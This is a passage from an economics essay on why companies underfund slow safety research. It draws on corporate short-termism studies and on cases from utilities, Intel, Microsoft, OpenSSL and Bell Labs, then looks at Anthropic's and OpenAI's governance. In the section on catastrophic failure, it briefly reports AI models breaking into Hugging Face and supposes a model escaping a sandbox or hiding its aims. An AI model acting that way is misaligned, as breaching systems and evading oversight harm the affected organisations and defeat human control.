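Companies may behave this way even without pressure from the stock market. The survey included a few dozen private companies, and 86% of them would also cut discretionary spending to meet a target. Their executives worried much more than those at listed companies about breaking the conditions of their loans. A privately owned AI lab with large debts could face similar pressure.

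Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, looked for the same behaviour in the accounts of around 1,500 listed US firms between 1990 and 2018. Terry compared firms whose profits narrowly met analysts' forecasts with firms whose profits narrowly missed them. The two groups should differ only by luck unless some firms acted to meet the forecast.

R&D grew 4.4 percentage points more slowly at the firms that had narrowly met their forecasts, and growth in new patents over the next four years was 23% lower. Their top executives earned 3.6% more and were less likely to leave in the following year. Spending on buildings and equipment did not clearly differ. Accounting rules may explain why, because US firms subtract R&D from profits immediately but spread the cost of a building over many years. Cutting R&D therefore raises this year's profits more than an equal cut to building. An AI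 lab under pressure to show a profit would gain more, at first, from dismissing interpretability researchers than from cancelling a secure data centre of the same cost.

Firms partly choose which side of a profit target they land on, so Terry treats these gaps as a sign of manipulation, not as a measure of what targets cause. To estimate the overall effect, Terry built a model in which managers enjoy running large research programmes and would otherwise spend too much on them. Profit targets restrain them, which raises the average firm's value by about 1%. But other firms and consumers lose some of the benefits of research, so the economy grows about 0.05 percentage points a year more slowly.

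In the model, this pressure adds 2.4% to the average cost of R&D. The same increase would raise the cost of the slow project in the running example from 10 to 10.24 and lower its break-even discount rate from 17.3% to 17.0%. A 20% displacement hazard reduces the project's value far more. However, Terry's figure is an average over all R&D, and managers may concentrate their cuts on projects whose loss nobody will notice for years.

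### Going public

Comparing listed companies with private ones is difficult because a company may go public just after a breakthrough that it would not have repeated even if it had stayed private. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, avoided this problem by studying only firms that had applied to list on the stock market, some of which later withdrew. Because the firms that went ahead may have been stronger than those that withdrew, Bernstein used movements in the Nasdaq share index during the two months after each application. A fall in the index made firms more likely to withdraw but was largely unrelated to how inventive they would be over the next five years.

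Going public cut the novelty of a firm's inventions by about 40%, measured by how often later patents cited them. The number of patents did not change. Skilled inventors left, and the work of those who stayed became less novel. The newly listed firms also bought other companies, and almost a third of their patents over the next five years came from these purchases. The bought patents were of higher quality than the firms' own. *Going Public*, another study from the same year, also associates listing with fewer breakthrough innovations.

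Pressure on managers seems to be part of the reason. In a 2011 draft, Bernstein found that novelty fell less at firms whose chief executive also chaired the board, which made the executive harder to dismiss. Inventors may also lose motivation once they can sell their shares. In *IPOs and Innovation* (2012), Bernstein warned against concluding that going public harms innovation overall. The prospect of going public may encourage people to start inventive companies, and inventors who leave may found new ones.

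Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to go public, but Bernstein's estimate is a poor forecast for either. Going public might change them less because they already answer to large outside investors. Citations also measure an invention's influence, not how long it took to pay off. The finding about purchases may apply better. After going public, a lab could buy interpretability tools instead of developing them, as OpenAI has discussed doing with Goodfire, but someone else would have to fund the early years of development.

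### Are stock markets really impatient?

Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, argues in *Stock Market Short-Termism's Impact* (2018) that the stock market gets too much of the blame for short-term thinking. If it were reducing long-term investment across the US economy, R&D should have fallen as a share of the economy, but it had risen. Investment in buildings and equipment had weakened, but it had also done so in countries where stock markets matter less. America's most valuable companies, including Amazon and Google, were spending heavily on research. Roe adds that a private company or venture capital fund can take up a good project that listed firms neglect.

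Share prices support part of this argument. Chan, Martin and Kensinger found in *Corporate Research and Development Expenditures and Share Value* (1990) that shares rose on average when companies announced more R&D, even if their profits were falling. The rise was among high-technology firms, while shares in low-technology firms tended to fall. Investors can also penalise cuts, though slowly. *Making Sense of Cents* (Bhojraj, Hribar and colleagues, 2009) examined firms that had narrowly beaten forecasts with the help of cuts to discretionary spending or favourable accounting. Their shares did better at first than those of firms that had narrowly missed without such measures, but worse over the following three years. A manager who expected to leave within a year could therefore still profit from the cut.

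Investors waited years for Amazon's profits, and those who value OpenAI and Anthropic in the trillions must also be counting on distant profits. These investors do not seem to object to late returns in principle, but they expect the company to keep the profits they are waiting for. A safety result that mainly protects the public gives them no such reason to wait.

Firms can also spend heavily on research overall while neglecting particular kinds. The drug industry spends heavily on R&D but has run very few trials to prevent cancer. Roe's evidence therefore weakens the claim that stock markets make firms short-sighted in general, but it doesn't show that firms fund slow research with large spillovers.

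### Does competition reduce research?

Competition can increase research as well as reduce it. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) studied listed British firms from 1973 to 1994, using profit margins to measure competition and citation-weighted patents to measure innovation. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell.

The explanation is that competition affects firms differently depending on how close they are in technology. When two firms have equally good technology, fierce competition keeps both their profits low, so each has a strong reason to invest and get ahead. A firm that is already behind has less reason to invest, because catching up would only bring it into the same fierce competition. As competition increases, more industries end up with a clear leader and followers discouraged from investing, and innovation falls.

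The curve doesn't appear everywhere. *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited* (Hashmi, 2013) found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation among US firms. In a laboratory experiment reported in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2018), more competition made evenly matched rivals invest more and followers invest less. The drop among followers was larger when the time horizon was short.

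Frontier labs are close rivals, so this theory predicts that they will spend heavily on research, and they do. But the theory is about research that puts a firm ahead. That would include interpretability work that helps engineers train a better model, but not a proof that protects outsiders from a rare disaster. Patent counts also don't show whether an invention took one year or ten. The inverted U is therefore good evidence against assuming that competition lowers research spending overall, but it provides little evidence about slow safety work.

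### The decline of corporate science

In *The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D* (2018), Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi came closer to measuring slow research because they counted scientific papers as well as patents. They found that large US companies moved away from science between 1980 and 2006, and that their researchers published less in a range of industries. Investors also came to value a company's scientific research less, but valued its patents about as much as before. Changes in publishing habits did not seem to be the main explanation for these trends, and inventors still used science as much as they had earlier.

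An earlier version of the paper, *Killing the Golden Goose?* (2015), linked the decline to globalisation and to companies focusing on fewer lines of business. The second link fits Nelson's point about Du Pont, since a company in fewer businesses has less use for a surprising discovery. But companies may also have cut their own science because they could get more of it from universities and start-ups, in which case society might lose little.

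Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021) tested the role of spillovers in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* by tracing which patents cited each company's scientific papers. Companies did more research when their own inventions drew on it, and less when their rivals' inventions did. This is unusually direct evidence that the share of the benefits a firm captures affects how much science it pays for.

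Frontier labs should respond to the same incentive when a rival can use their interpretability research to build a better product. As in Gan's model, the exception is a method that lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy every lab, because the lab that invents the method benefits when rivals copy it.

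## How have firms treated comparable engineering investments?

For most of the twentieth century, a typical American electric utility had no rivals in its territory. A state commission set its prices and usually let it add the cost of research to customers' bills. In the 1990s, states began opening their markets to competition at different speeds, so economists could compare what happened to research at utilities that faced rivals sooner with what happened at those that faced them later.

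### Electric utilities lose their monopolies

Using data from 1990 to 2000, Sanyal and Cohen (2009) found in *Powering Progress* that both competition and the prospect of it reduced utilities' R&D, which fell by 78.6% after restructuring. Utilities began cutting early, sometimes when they only expected their state to act. Spending recovered once the new rules became clear, then fell again when the state passed its law.

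Long-term and collaborative research suffered most. *Electric Utility Restructuring* (1998), testimony from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), reports that utilities' spending on electricity research fell by about a third between 1993 and 1996, to $476 million. Research managers said their companies were cutting costs wherever they could to prepare for competition. They judged projects by the chance of a near-term return, and were moving money from longer-term and collaborative work, including their joint research institute, to private projects with a short payback. *Research Support for the Power Industry*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the electric and gas industry cut basic research by two thirds between 1995 and 1996.

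Competitive discounting would predict this pattern, but restructuring both exposed utilities to rivals and ended the guarantee that customers would pay for their research. In *Deregulation, Restructuring and Changing R&D Paradigms in the US Electric Utility Industry*, Cohen and Sanyal (2005) call research under the old system "essentially costless and riskless" for the utility. Frontier labs have never had such a guarantee, so the 78.6% figure is a poor estimate of how competition affects a firm that already pays for its own research.

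The size of the fall is also uncertain. In their 2005 paper, the same two economists compared utilities in states that had begun to consider deregulation by 1996 with utilities elsewhere. After 1992, when a federal law encouraged competition, R&D fell about 18% more in the first group, a difference that was significant only at the 10% level. This comparison may understate the effect, because by 1997 only seven states had taken no action, and utilities there could expect deregulation too. Around 1998, some large spenders sold their power plants and moved research to affiliates that did not have to report it to the federal regulator. The 2005 paper stops at 1997 for that reason, but the later study continues to 2000, so part of the fall it found may be research that moved to affiliates.

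The economists' explanation changed too. In 2005 they found that the expectation of deregulation reduced research spending but that actual competition increased it, so they attributed the decline to uncertainty and thought spending might recover. With three more years of data, they found that competition also reduced research spending.

Some of the lost research may have had little value, since a utility that could bill its customers for any approved project had little reason to reject weak ones. Jamasb and Pollitt (2005), in *Deregulation and R&D in Network Industries*, accept that part of the fall in research spending may reflect general gains in efficiency, and that the industry seemed to get more innovation from each unit of that spending. But research spending fell much faster than utilities' other costs, and they worry that less basic research will mean fewer radical advances later.

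The British case helps separate the two causes. After the government privatised the industry around 1990, research by the generation and transmission companies collapsed, and they almost stopped patenting. The local distribution networks remained monopolies. *Why and How to Subsidise Energy R+D* (Jamasb and Pollitt, 2015) shows that the networks' research rose from a low level after 2005, when the regulator let them recover up to 90% of their innovation spending from customers. Since the networks' competition had not changed, the promise of repayment must have mattered by itself. Much of the American fall could therefore have come from losing that promise. However, the British money mostly paid for trials of nearly finished equipment, and patenting by the former state companies did not recover.

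Studies of the whole electricity sector disagree. Marino, Parrotta and Valletta (2019), in *Electricity (de)regulation and innovation*, found that patents fell after major deregulation in a sample of 31 countries. Cambini, Caviggioli and Scellato found that both R&D and patents rose in 16 European countries. Sector-wide figures include equipment makers, which sell to many utilities and so capture more of an invention's value than any one utility can. Jamasb and Pollitt report that equipment makers in the European Union spent about €7.9 billion on research in both 1985 and 2004, while the utilities' own research spending fell from €3.8 billion to €1.1 billion. The studies therefore disagree mainly about whether other companies made up for the utilities' cuts.

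### Intel after the Pentium bug

In 1994 users discovered that Intel's Pentium chip gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions. The chip looked up intermediate values in a table. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) shows that a mathematical mistake had left out 16 entries, five of which could cause errors. Intel considered the problem extremely minor, but after weeks of mockery and bad publicity it agreed to replace the chips and took a $475 million charge. Intel's 1994 annual report describes the episode as a turning point, because PCs had become consumer products and their buyers expected more.

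Intel could respond quickly because the research had already begun. According to slides by Intel engineer O'Leary (*Chips with Confidence*, 2016), the company and an industry consortium had been funding academic work on hardware verification since 1990. Intel formed its own research group early in 1995, within months of the bug. By 1998 the group had verified the Pentium Pro's whole floating-point unit, which handles arithmetic on fractions. Intel began using the technique in production in 1999, about four years after it formed the group and nine years after it first funded the research.

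The first large-scale use of formal verification was on the Pentium 4. Bentley's *Validating the Intel® Pentium® 4 Microprocessor* reports that it found over 100, or little more than 1%, of the 7,855 logic bugs that engineers recorded before sending the design to the factory. Intel believed its other checks before manufacture would have missed about 20 of the bugs found this way. Two were arithmetic errors that could have led to another recall. One of these would have affected about one in 500 million trillion random multiplications, so ordinary testing had almost no chance of finding it.

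Verification later replaced much of the testing. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues) describes about 20 person-years of work on the part of the Core i7 that carries out its computations. Three bugs in that part still reached the first manufactured chips, fewer than in any other major part of the design. The verification team was about the size of an ordinary testing team, or slightly larger, so by then the proofs added little to the cost.

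Much of the saving came from reuse. According to O'Leary, many of Intel's arithmetic proofs derive from those for the Pentium 4. The first seL4 kernel also had reusable tools and proofs, but its developers could not count on building the next kernel themselves. Intel expected to design every later generation of its own chips, so it kept most of the gain from work it had paid for once.

O'Leary cites a 2003 estimate that another bug like the one behind Intel's earlier recall would by then cost $12 billion, because Intel was selling so many more chips. If we assume for illustration that a person-year cost $300,000, the 20 person-years of work on the Core i7 would have cost $6 million. The work would then have been worth doing if it lowered the chance of one such recall by at least 0.05 percentage points.

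Intel paid for the Pentium recall, but IBM, AMD and the smaller chip designer Centaur use similar methods, O'Leary notes. The recall therefore does not explain the whole industry's behaviour. The other companies may have learned from Intel's loss, or found the technique worthwhile without it.

### Microsoft's two security drives

In January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to put security ahead of new features, in a programme called Trustworthy Computing. The Code Red and Nimda worms had spread through the company's web server software in 2001. Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) includes an engineer's account of a smaller trial that autumn, when the .NET team paused development to train its staff and look for security bugs. In December the engineer spent two hours explaining vulnerabilities to Gates.

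Microsoft then stopped work on Windows. *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing* (Olavsrud, 2002) reports that more than 8,500 engineers reviewed existing code instead of writing more, and that the halt lasted nearly two months rather than the 30 days Gates had expected. The effort cost over $100 million in about six months. *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security* (Fisher, 2002) attributes most of that to the pause in writing code. For an AI lab, too, the largest cost of safety work may be the delay to its next product.

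The benefits took longer, because customers had to install new versions before they got much of the protection. Two more worms, Slammer and Blaster, spread through Microsoft software in 2003. Much of the gain went to people other than Microsoft, since a worm on one company's server can attack other companies' servers.

Competition was probably not the main reason Microsoft had neglected security. US courts had recently found that it held a monopoly in PC operating systems, so it faced little risk of being displaced in that market. Its customers bore most of the losses from attacks and had few alternatives, which gave the company little reason to spend more on security. An AI lab could likewise underfund safety after winning the race.

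Microsoft folded its separate Trustworthy Computing group into other divisions in 2014. Nine years later, Chinese state hackers got into its email service and read the messages of senior US officials. A government review board judged that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate (quoted in Schneier, 2024, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*). It also found that this culture had "deprioritized" investment in security (ITPro, *Microsoft slammed for "cascade of security failures" during 2023 email breach response*). Microsoft's 2002 commitment had clearly not been enough to prevent the intrusion, though the board did not show that closing the group had caused it.

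Microsoft started a second programme in November 2023. Its *Prioritizing security above all else* (2024), published after the board's report, committed the entire company to the work. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025) gives Microsoft's estimate that the effort had by then used the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months. That is about 31,000 person-years, over 20 times the labour of the 2002 halt, though the estimate could include work that Microsoft would have done anyway.

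### Amazon and Android invest without a recall

Amazon's cloud business began using formal methods in 2011, with no public disaster to prompt it. Its engineers described in 2015 how they wrote precise models of their designs in a language called TLA+ and used a program to search for sequences of events that would break the designs. In the database service DynamoDB, the search found a fault that could lose customers' data after a particular series of 35 steps. Design reviews, code reviews and tests had all missed it. Engineers could learn the language and get useful results within two to three weeks.

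Checking a design takes much less work than fully proving the finished code correct. It also brings benefits almost at once, and the engineers found that it let them try bolder optimisations without fear of breaking something.

Amazon also funded slower work, spending four years on a formally verified replacement for the software that decides whether to allow each request to its cloud. Amazon deployed the new version in 2024, and it ran three times as fast as the old one. Amazon runs this software itself, so it saves on computing costs and would suffer directly from an error. As the largest cloud provider, it could also expect to still be in business when the project finished.

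Programs written in C and C++ can read or write memory that they should not touch, and in 2019 such errors accounted for 76% of vulnerabilities in Google's Android operating system. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors automatically. Google moved new code to memory-safe languages and left most of the old code alone. Rewriting Android would have taken many years, and vulnerabilities are concentrated in recent code and become rarer as engineers find and fix them.

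| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android | Share of all its vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 35% |
| 2024 | Fewer than 50 | 24% |
| 2025 | Not given here | Below 20% |

Google added other protections over the same period, so Rust and similar languages don't explain the whole fall. The company also reported that engineers withdrew Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes and spent 25% less time reviewing them. Teams that choose Rust may differ from those that don't, but a manager who trusted these figures could support the switch just to save engineers' time.

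Amazon shortened the payback period by checking designs before attempting proofs of code, and Google did so by protecting new code before old code. An AI lab might do the same by verifying security components as it writes them, instead of waiting until it can verify a whole system.

### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

OpenSSL is free software that encrypts connections to a large share of the world's websites. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read pieces of a server's memory, which could contain passwords or encryption keys. The flaw had been in released versions for two years.

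OpenSSL had one full-time developer. Steve Marquess, who managed the project's finances, wrote that donations usually came to about $2,000 a year, though it also earned money from consulting. Companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars relied on OpenSSL and could easily have paid for another developer. But each would have received only a small part of the benefit, and even a company that would have gained more than the developer cost had a reason to wait for someone else to pay.

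Heartbleed changed that within weeks. About a dozen companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years to a fund for neglected open-source projects. The pledges totalled about $3.9 million, and an early grant paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. The Linux Foundation, which ran the fund, replaced it with a broader security organisation in 2020. The companies had acted together once Heartbleed alarmed them, but they had committed only three years of funding to software that would need maintenance indefinitely.

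The pledges were less than 1% of what Intel spent on the Pentium bug. Intel had to replace its own faulty chips, while the cost of Heartbleed fell on thousands of organisations and their users, none of whom had a particular duty to fix OpenSSL.

### What made companies pay?

| Case | Cost | Time to pay off | Who gained | What changed spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities' research | $476 million in 1996 | Often many years | Customers and other utilities, as well as the funder | Competition and the loss of guaranteed repayment |
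| Intel's verification | 20 person-years for one part of the Core i7 | Four years to routine use | Mostly Intel | The Pentium recall |
| Microsoft's first security drive | Over $100 million in six months | Probably several years | Customers and other internet users, as well as Microsoft | Worms in 2001 |
| Amazon's formal methods | Weeks of training, or four years for the permission software | Weeks to four years | Mostly Amazon | Faults that tests missed, and faster software |
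| Android's safer languages | No published total | About three years to a large fall | Google, phone makers and users | Persistent memory errors |
| OpenSSL maintenance | A few salaries | Continuous | Almost everyone online | Heartbleed |

Intel, Microsoft and the backers of the OpenSSL fund invested after costly, visible failures. Amazon and Google invested without such a failure, but they controlled the products and got useful results early. None of these companies paid mainly for a distant benefit to other people. The utilities came closest, but their customers had to cover the cost.

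However, these cases are famous partly because of the failures. Few people write about a company that verified its chips and never had a recall, or about one that suffered a serious breach and changed nothing. Suppose 100 companies have a costly failure and ten of them respond with lasting investment, while another 40 companies invest without any failure. Case studies of only the first ten would suggest that failure always comes first, even though 80% of the companies that invested did so without one. They would also leave out the 90 companies that failed and made no lasting investment.

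The utility studies don't have this weakness, because they covered nearly all the large private utilities, whatever each had decided. So they show how often firms cut research more reliably than the other cases show why firms start it. But they measure only spending, and GAO could not tell what the lost research would have been worth.

Even in the famous cases, a failure explains the timing of a firm's response better than the result. Intel had funded verification research for four years before the bug that led to its recall. Without that research, Intel might have responded with more testing, which was available immediately, and had no proofs until much later.

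### When the first failure could be a catastrophe

Intel lost $475 million on the recall and remained one of the most profitable companies in its industry. Its managers also learned roughly what a bug could cost, and could compare that figure with the cost of preventing the next one. A lab cannot learn this way from a catastrophe that destroys it or kills many people. It has to act on an estimate, which is easier to dispute than a loss that has already happened.

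A lab would also pay for only part of a large enough disaster, because a company can lose no more than it is worth. If a lab worth $1 trillion caused $20 trillion of damage, its owners would bear at most 5% of the loss. A lab that weighed only its own losses would therefore spend far too little on prevention, even though bankruptcy would be a severe punishment.

Smaller incidents can give warning before a larger one. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI found computing power for monitoring within weeks. Such incidents are most useful when the later danger resembles them, as one arithmetic bug resembles another. A model that escapes a sandbox during a test may reveal little about how a more capable model would behave if it were hiding its aims.

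A warning also has to come early enough for slow research to finish in time. If a lab starts an eight-year project only after an incident in year three, the result arrives in year eleven. If the lab had already funded the first half of the work, as Intel had funded academic research before 1994, it could finish in year seven. It would still go four years without the protection, which is how long Intel took to get from its first verification group to routine use of verification.

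## Which arrangements inside a company have protected long-term research?

Intel funded verification research for four years before a recall made it urgent. A manager who demanded a useful result every year might have ended it in the second year. Economists have studied how to pay people who do long-term research, and a few companies have kept such research going for decades. AI companies have mostly tried instead to limit who can take control of the company.

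### Paying people to try things that may fail

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, models a worker who chooses between a familiar method and a new one in each of two periods. The familiar method has a known chance of success, *p*. The new one has a lower chance at first, *q*, but if it works once, its expected chance of working again rises to *q*⁺, which is higher than *p*. The worker keeps the new method after a success and goes back to the old one after a failure. Trying it is worthwhile if

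*q* ≥ *p* / (1 + *q*⁺ − *p*)

Suppose an established method has a 50% chance of working (*p*), and a new method that works once has a 75% chance of working again (*q*⁺). The worker should then try the new method if it has at least a 40% chance of working the first time. A 40% chance is worse than the established method's 50%, but the first try helps the worker decide which method to use next.

This assumes that both periods count equally. In the running example, a lab with a 20% displacement hazard values a benefit eight years away at 16% of its full size. If the second period were discounted that heavily, the cutoff would rise to 48%, and the lab would try a new method only if it was almost as good as the old one from the start.

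Manso then adds an employer who has to motivate the worker. Ordinary performance pay discourages exploration because it punishes the early failures that exploration tends to bring. The best contract for exploration tolerates early failure, or even rewards it, and pays well for late success. Under this contract, a worker who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who does the reverse. The worker also needs job security, quick feedback and an employer who is committed to the pay plan. The threat of dismissal deters laziness but also pushes people towards familiar methods, so its overall effect is ambiguous.

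*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested the theory in experiments with 379 people. In the main one, each participant ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, recipe, colour and price. Participants received a letter in which the previous manager recommended a decent strategy for the business district and admitted to never having tried anywhere else. The most profitable location was by a school, but only with a very different recipe and a lower price. The groups differed only in how the researchers paid them.

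| Pay | Ended at the best location |
|---|---|
| Half the profits from all 20 periods | 40% |
| Fixed wage | 60% |
| Half the profits from the last ten periods only | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends halfway if early profits are low | 45% |
| The same, with a payment if the game ends halfway | 65% |

People on a fixed wage explored, but less systematically than those paid for late profits. 55% kept careful records, compared with 82% of those paid for late profits. The threat of an early end removed most of the advantage of paying for late profits.

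The experiment took about an hour, and participants learned their profits after every period. A researcher in alignment theory may go years without such clear feedback. The results therefore support protecting slow research more strongly when it has good intermediate measures of progress.

### Bell Labs and the telephone monopoly

Bell Labs was the research arm of AT&T, which ran most of America's telephone network until 1984. Its scientists invented the transistor in 1947, and Claude Shannon developed information theory there around the same time. Most of its staff did more ordinary engineering for the network.

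The money for research at Bell Labs came largely from telephone customers. AT&T's local companies paid AT&T a licence fee, set for decades as a percentage of their revenue, and AT&T spent part of it on research. Regulators generally let the local companies include the fee in the costs that telephone prices covered. Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, paid Bell Labs separately to develop specific products.

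This arrangement removed most of the competitive discount. AT&T had little reason to fear that a rival would displace it within ten years, and it could recover the cost of research even if other industries got most of the benefit. The electric utilities had a similar guarantee before restructuring but never built anything comparable to Bell Labs, so guaranteed cost recovery was not enough by itself. Bell Labs also had managers who gave good scientists years of freedom, and AT&T's network was so large that advances in physics or mathematics were often useful to it.

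In return, AT&T accepted limits on its prices and its business. The US government sued in 1949 to separate AT&T from Western Electric. The 1956 settlement let AT&T keep Western Electric but barred it from most markets other than telephone service, so it could not sell computers commercially even though it had invented the transistor. AT&T also had to license its existing patents to other companies, mostly without charge. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues found that other firms then built more on Bell's patents, but not in telephone equipment, where AT&T still controlled the market.

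A monopolist may also hold back research that threatens its business. In the 1930s AT&T shelved Bell Labs' work on magnetic recording, partly because managers feared that people would use the telephone less if someone could record their calls.

The 1984 break-up of AT&T split off the local companies and ended the licence fee. AT&T kept most of Bell Labs, while the local companies set up a joint research organisation of their own. Important physics continued at Bell Labs through the 1980s, but managers increasingly tied research to the needs of particular businesses. In 1996 most of the lab went to Lucent, an equipment maker that AT&T spun off, and Lucent made deep cuts when the telecoms market crashed a few years later. By 2008 its successor, Alcatel-Lucent, was pulling out of basic research in materials and semiconductors.

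The crash and the spin-off make it hard to tell how much of the decline came from losing the fee. The history suggests that a laboratory can survive for ten years or more after losing the arrangement that paid for it, so a lab that still does good long-term research may already have lost its protection.

### Xerox PARC

Xerox opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970, when patents gave the company a near-monopoly in plain-paper copiers. Within a few years PARC's researchers had built the laser printer, the Ethernet system for connecting computers, and the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse and windows on its screen.

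The copier monopoly soon weakened. A 1975 settlement with US competition authorities required Xerox to license its patents, and Japanese manufacturers took much of the market. Xerox had no regulator to guarantee that it would recover its research costs, but it kept PARC until 2023, when it donated the centre to the non-profit SRI International. Management can therefore keep a research centre open for decades without a secure monopoly or guaranteed cost recovery, though PARC never again influenced computing as much as it had in its first decade.

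Xerox captured little of the value of the personal computer. Its commercial machine, the Star, went on sale in 1981 at more than $16,000 per workstation and sold poorly. Apple and Microsoft made fortunes from similar ideas, and several of PARC's best people left to join or found other companies. The laser printer was an exception and probably earned Xerox more than PARC had cost. It fitted a business that Xerox already understood, which is the advantage Nelson saw in Du Pont's work on polymers.

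PARC was far from Xerox's headquarters and factories, which helped its researchers ignore copiers but made it harder for them to get products built. A frontier lab that isolated its safety researchers in the same way might get good tools that its own engineers never used. Those tools would reduce risk only if rivals adopted them, in which case the public would benefit even if the lab failed to capture the value of its research.

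### Who controls Anthropic?

Frontier labs have no guaranteed income like Bell Labs' licence fee. Anthropic's main protections concern its legal form and its voting rights.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose in its charter. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public, gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors must balance this purpose against stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company affects, but they don't have to put it above profit. In court, they could use this duty to defend spending on slow safety research or to defend spending very little on it. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only stockholders can sue if directors fail to balance these interests.

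Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the company's legal form allows directors to weigh the public interest but doesn't make them accountable to the public. Anthropic therefore created a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and gave it the power to choose directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the original design, in which the Trust chose one of five directors at first and a majority later. The Trust also receives advance notice of certain major decisions.

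Anthropic now has five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
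| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders normally choose them. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' share of the vote follows the split among Class A holders if most founders can't agree, and disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The Trust's share has no expiry date.

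The founders' power depends very little on how much of the company they own. By Lichtenberg's figures, together they held roughly a tenth of it at the time of the filing. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but 50.1% of the general vote.

### Who can overrule the Trust?

Directors chosen by the Trust became a majority of the board only in April 2026, according to the business ethicist Kingston. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the Trust's seats was vacant by early October. That left the board evenly split between three directors chosen by the Trust and three others, and the charter let the chief executive break a tie.

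The Trust influences research budgets mainly by choosing directors, who supervise the managers who set those budgets. It can't set strategy or run the company from day to day. The trustees choose their own successors, so investors can't replace them in an ordinary vote.

But others can change the Trust itself. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out before the listing that a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Loops found no such provision in the charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new structure as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

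Employees may care more about the mission than outside investors do, so their consent could be a useful check on the founders. But they also own shares and may want the company to grow quickly. So the Trust is most likely to protect slow research when founders or employees already support it, or at least don't strongly object.

Mowshowitz also describes the trustees as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. They are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Trustees may need independence more than technical knowledge when they choose directors, but they would find it harder to judge whether a company had neglected a particular line of research, and would have to rely on advice.

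*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the arguments for and against the company's structure. Defenders say it could protect long-term research from investors who want faster returns, while critics say it leaves decisions that affect many people to a small group. In Manso's terms, the structure gives leaders job security, which makes them freer to fund work that may fail. Bernstein found that novelty fell less after listing at firms whose chief executive was harder to dismiss, which supports the defenders' argument. But job security also leaves leaders free to spend the money on speeding up the race between labs.

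Investors accept such terms. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't show that founder control caused the difference, because the most sought-after companies can most easily insist on such control.

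### Will Anthropic slow down alone?

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic's prospectus warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic does not promise there to slow down alone. Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company, but wants other measures to slow frontier development to apply across the industry. It also describes AI that helps build its own successors as central to the business, and warns that it will lose to rivals without such AI.

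This fits Gan's model, in which a racing lab accepts a delay far more readily under a common rule. It also shows a limit of the share structure. A permanent voting majority can protect founders from pressure by their own stockholders, but it doesn't change the displacement hazard, so they may still fear OpenAI and Google.

A company can promise to fund long-term safety research more easily than it can promise to pause development, because a small theory team barely delays the next model. A company that refuses to slow down unless its competitors do could still fund such a team for ten years.

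### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI also combines a public benefit corporation with a separate body with a mission. Under an October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation took about 26% of the company and the power to appoint and remove its directors. Microsoft held about 27%, but without that power.

On questions of safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission and not stockholders' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation can also stop the company from releasing a model. On paper, this is stronger than Anthropic's duty to balance. But the rule applies most clearly to decisions such as whether to release a dangerous model. Directors could reasonably disagree about whether a budget for research with results due in eight years is a safety question or an ordinary business decision with some effect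 on safety.

The Foundation's independence is limited too, because at the start nearly all its directors also sat on the company's board. If the structure makes it hard for OpenAI to go public at a reasonable valuation, a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to change the agreement. Fortune also describes a paper in favor of Anthropic's model, though not because Anthropic has resolved the conflict between its mission and its investors.

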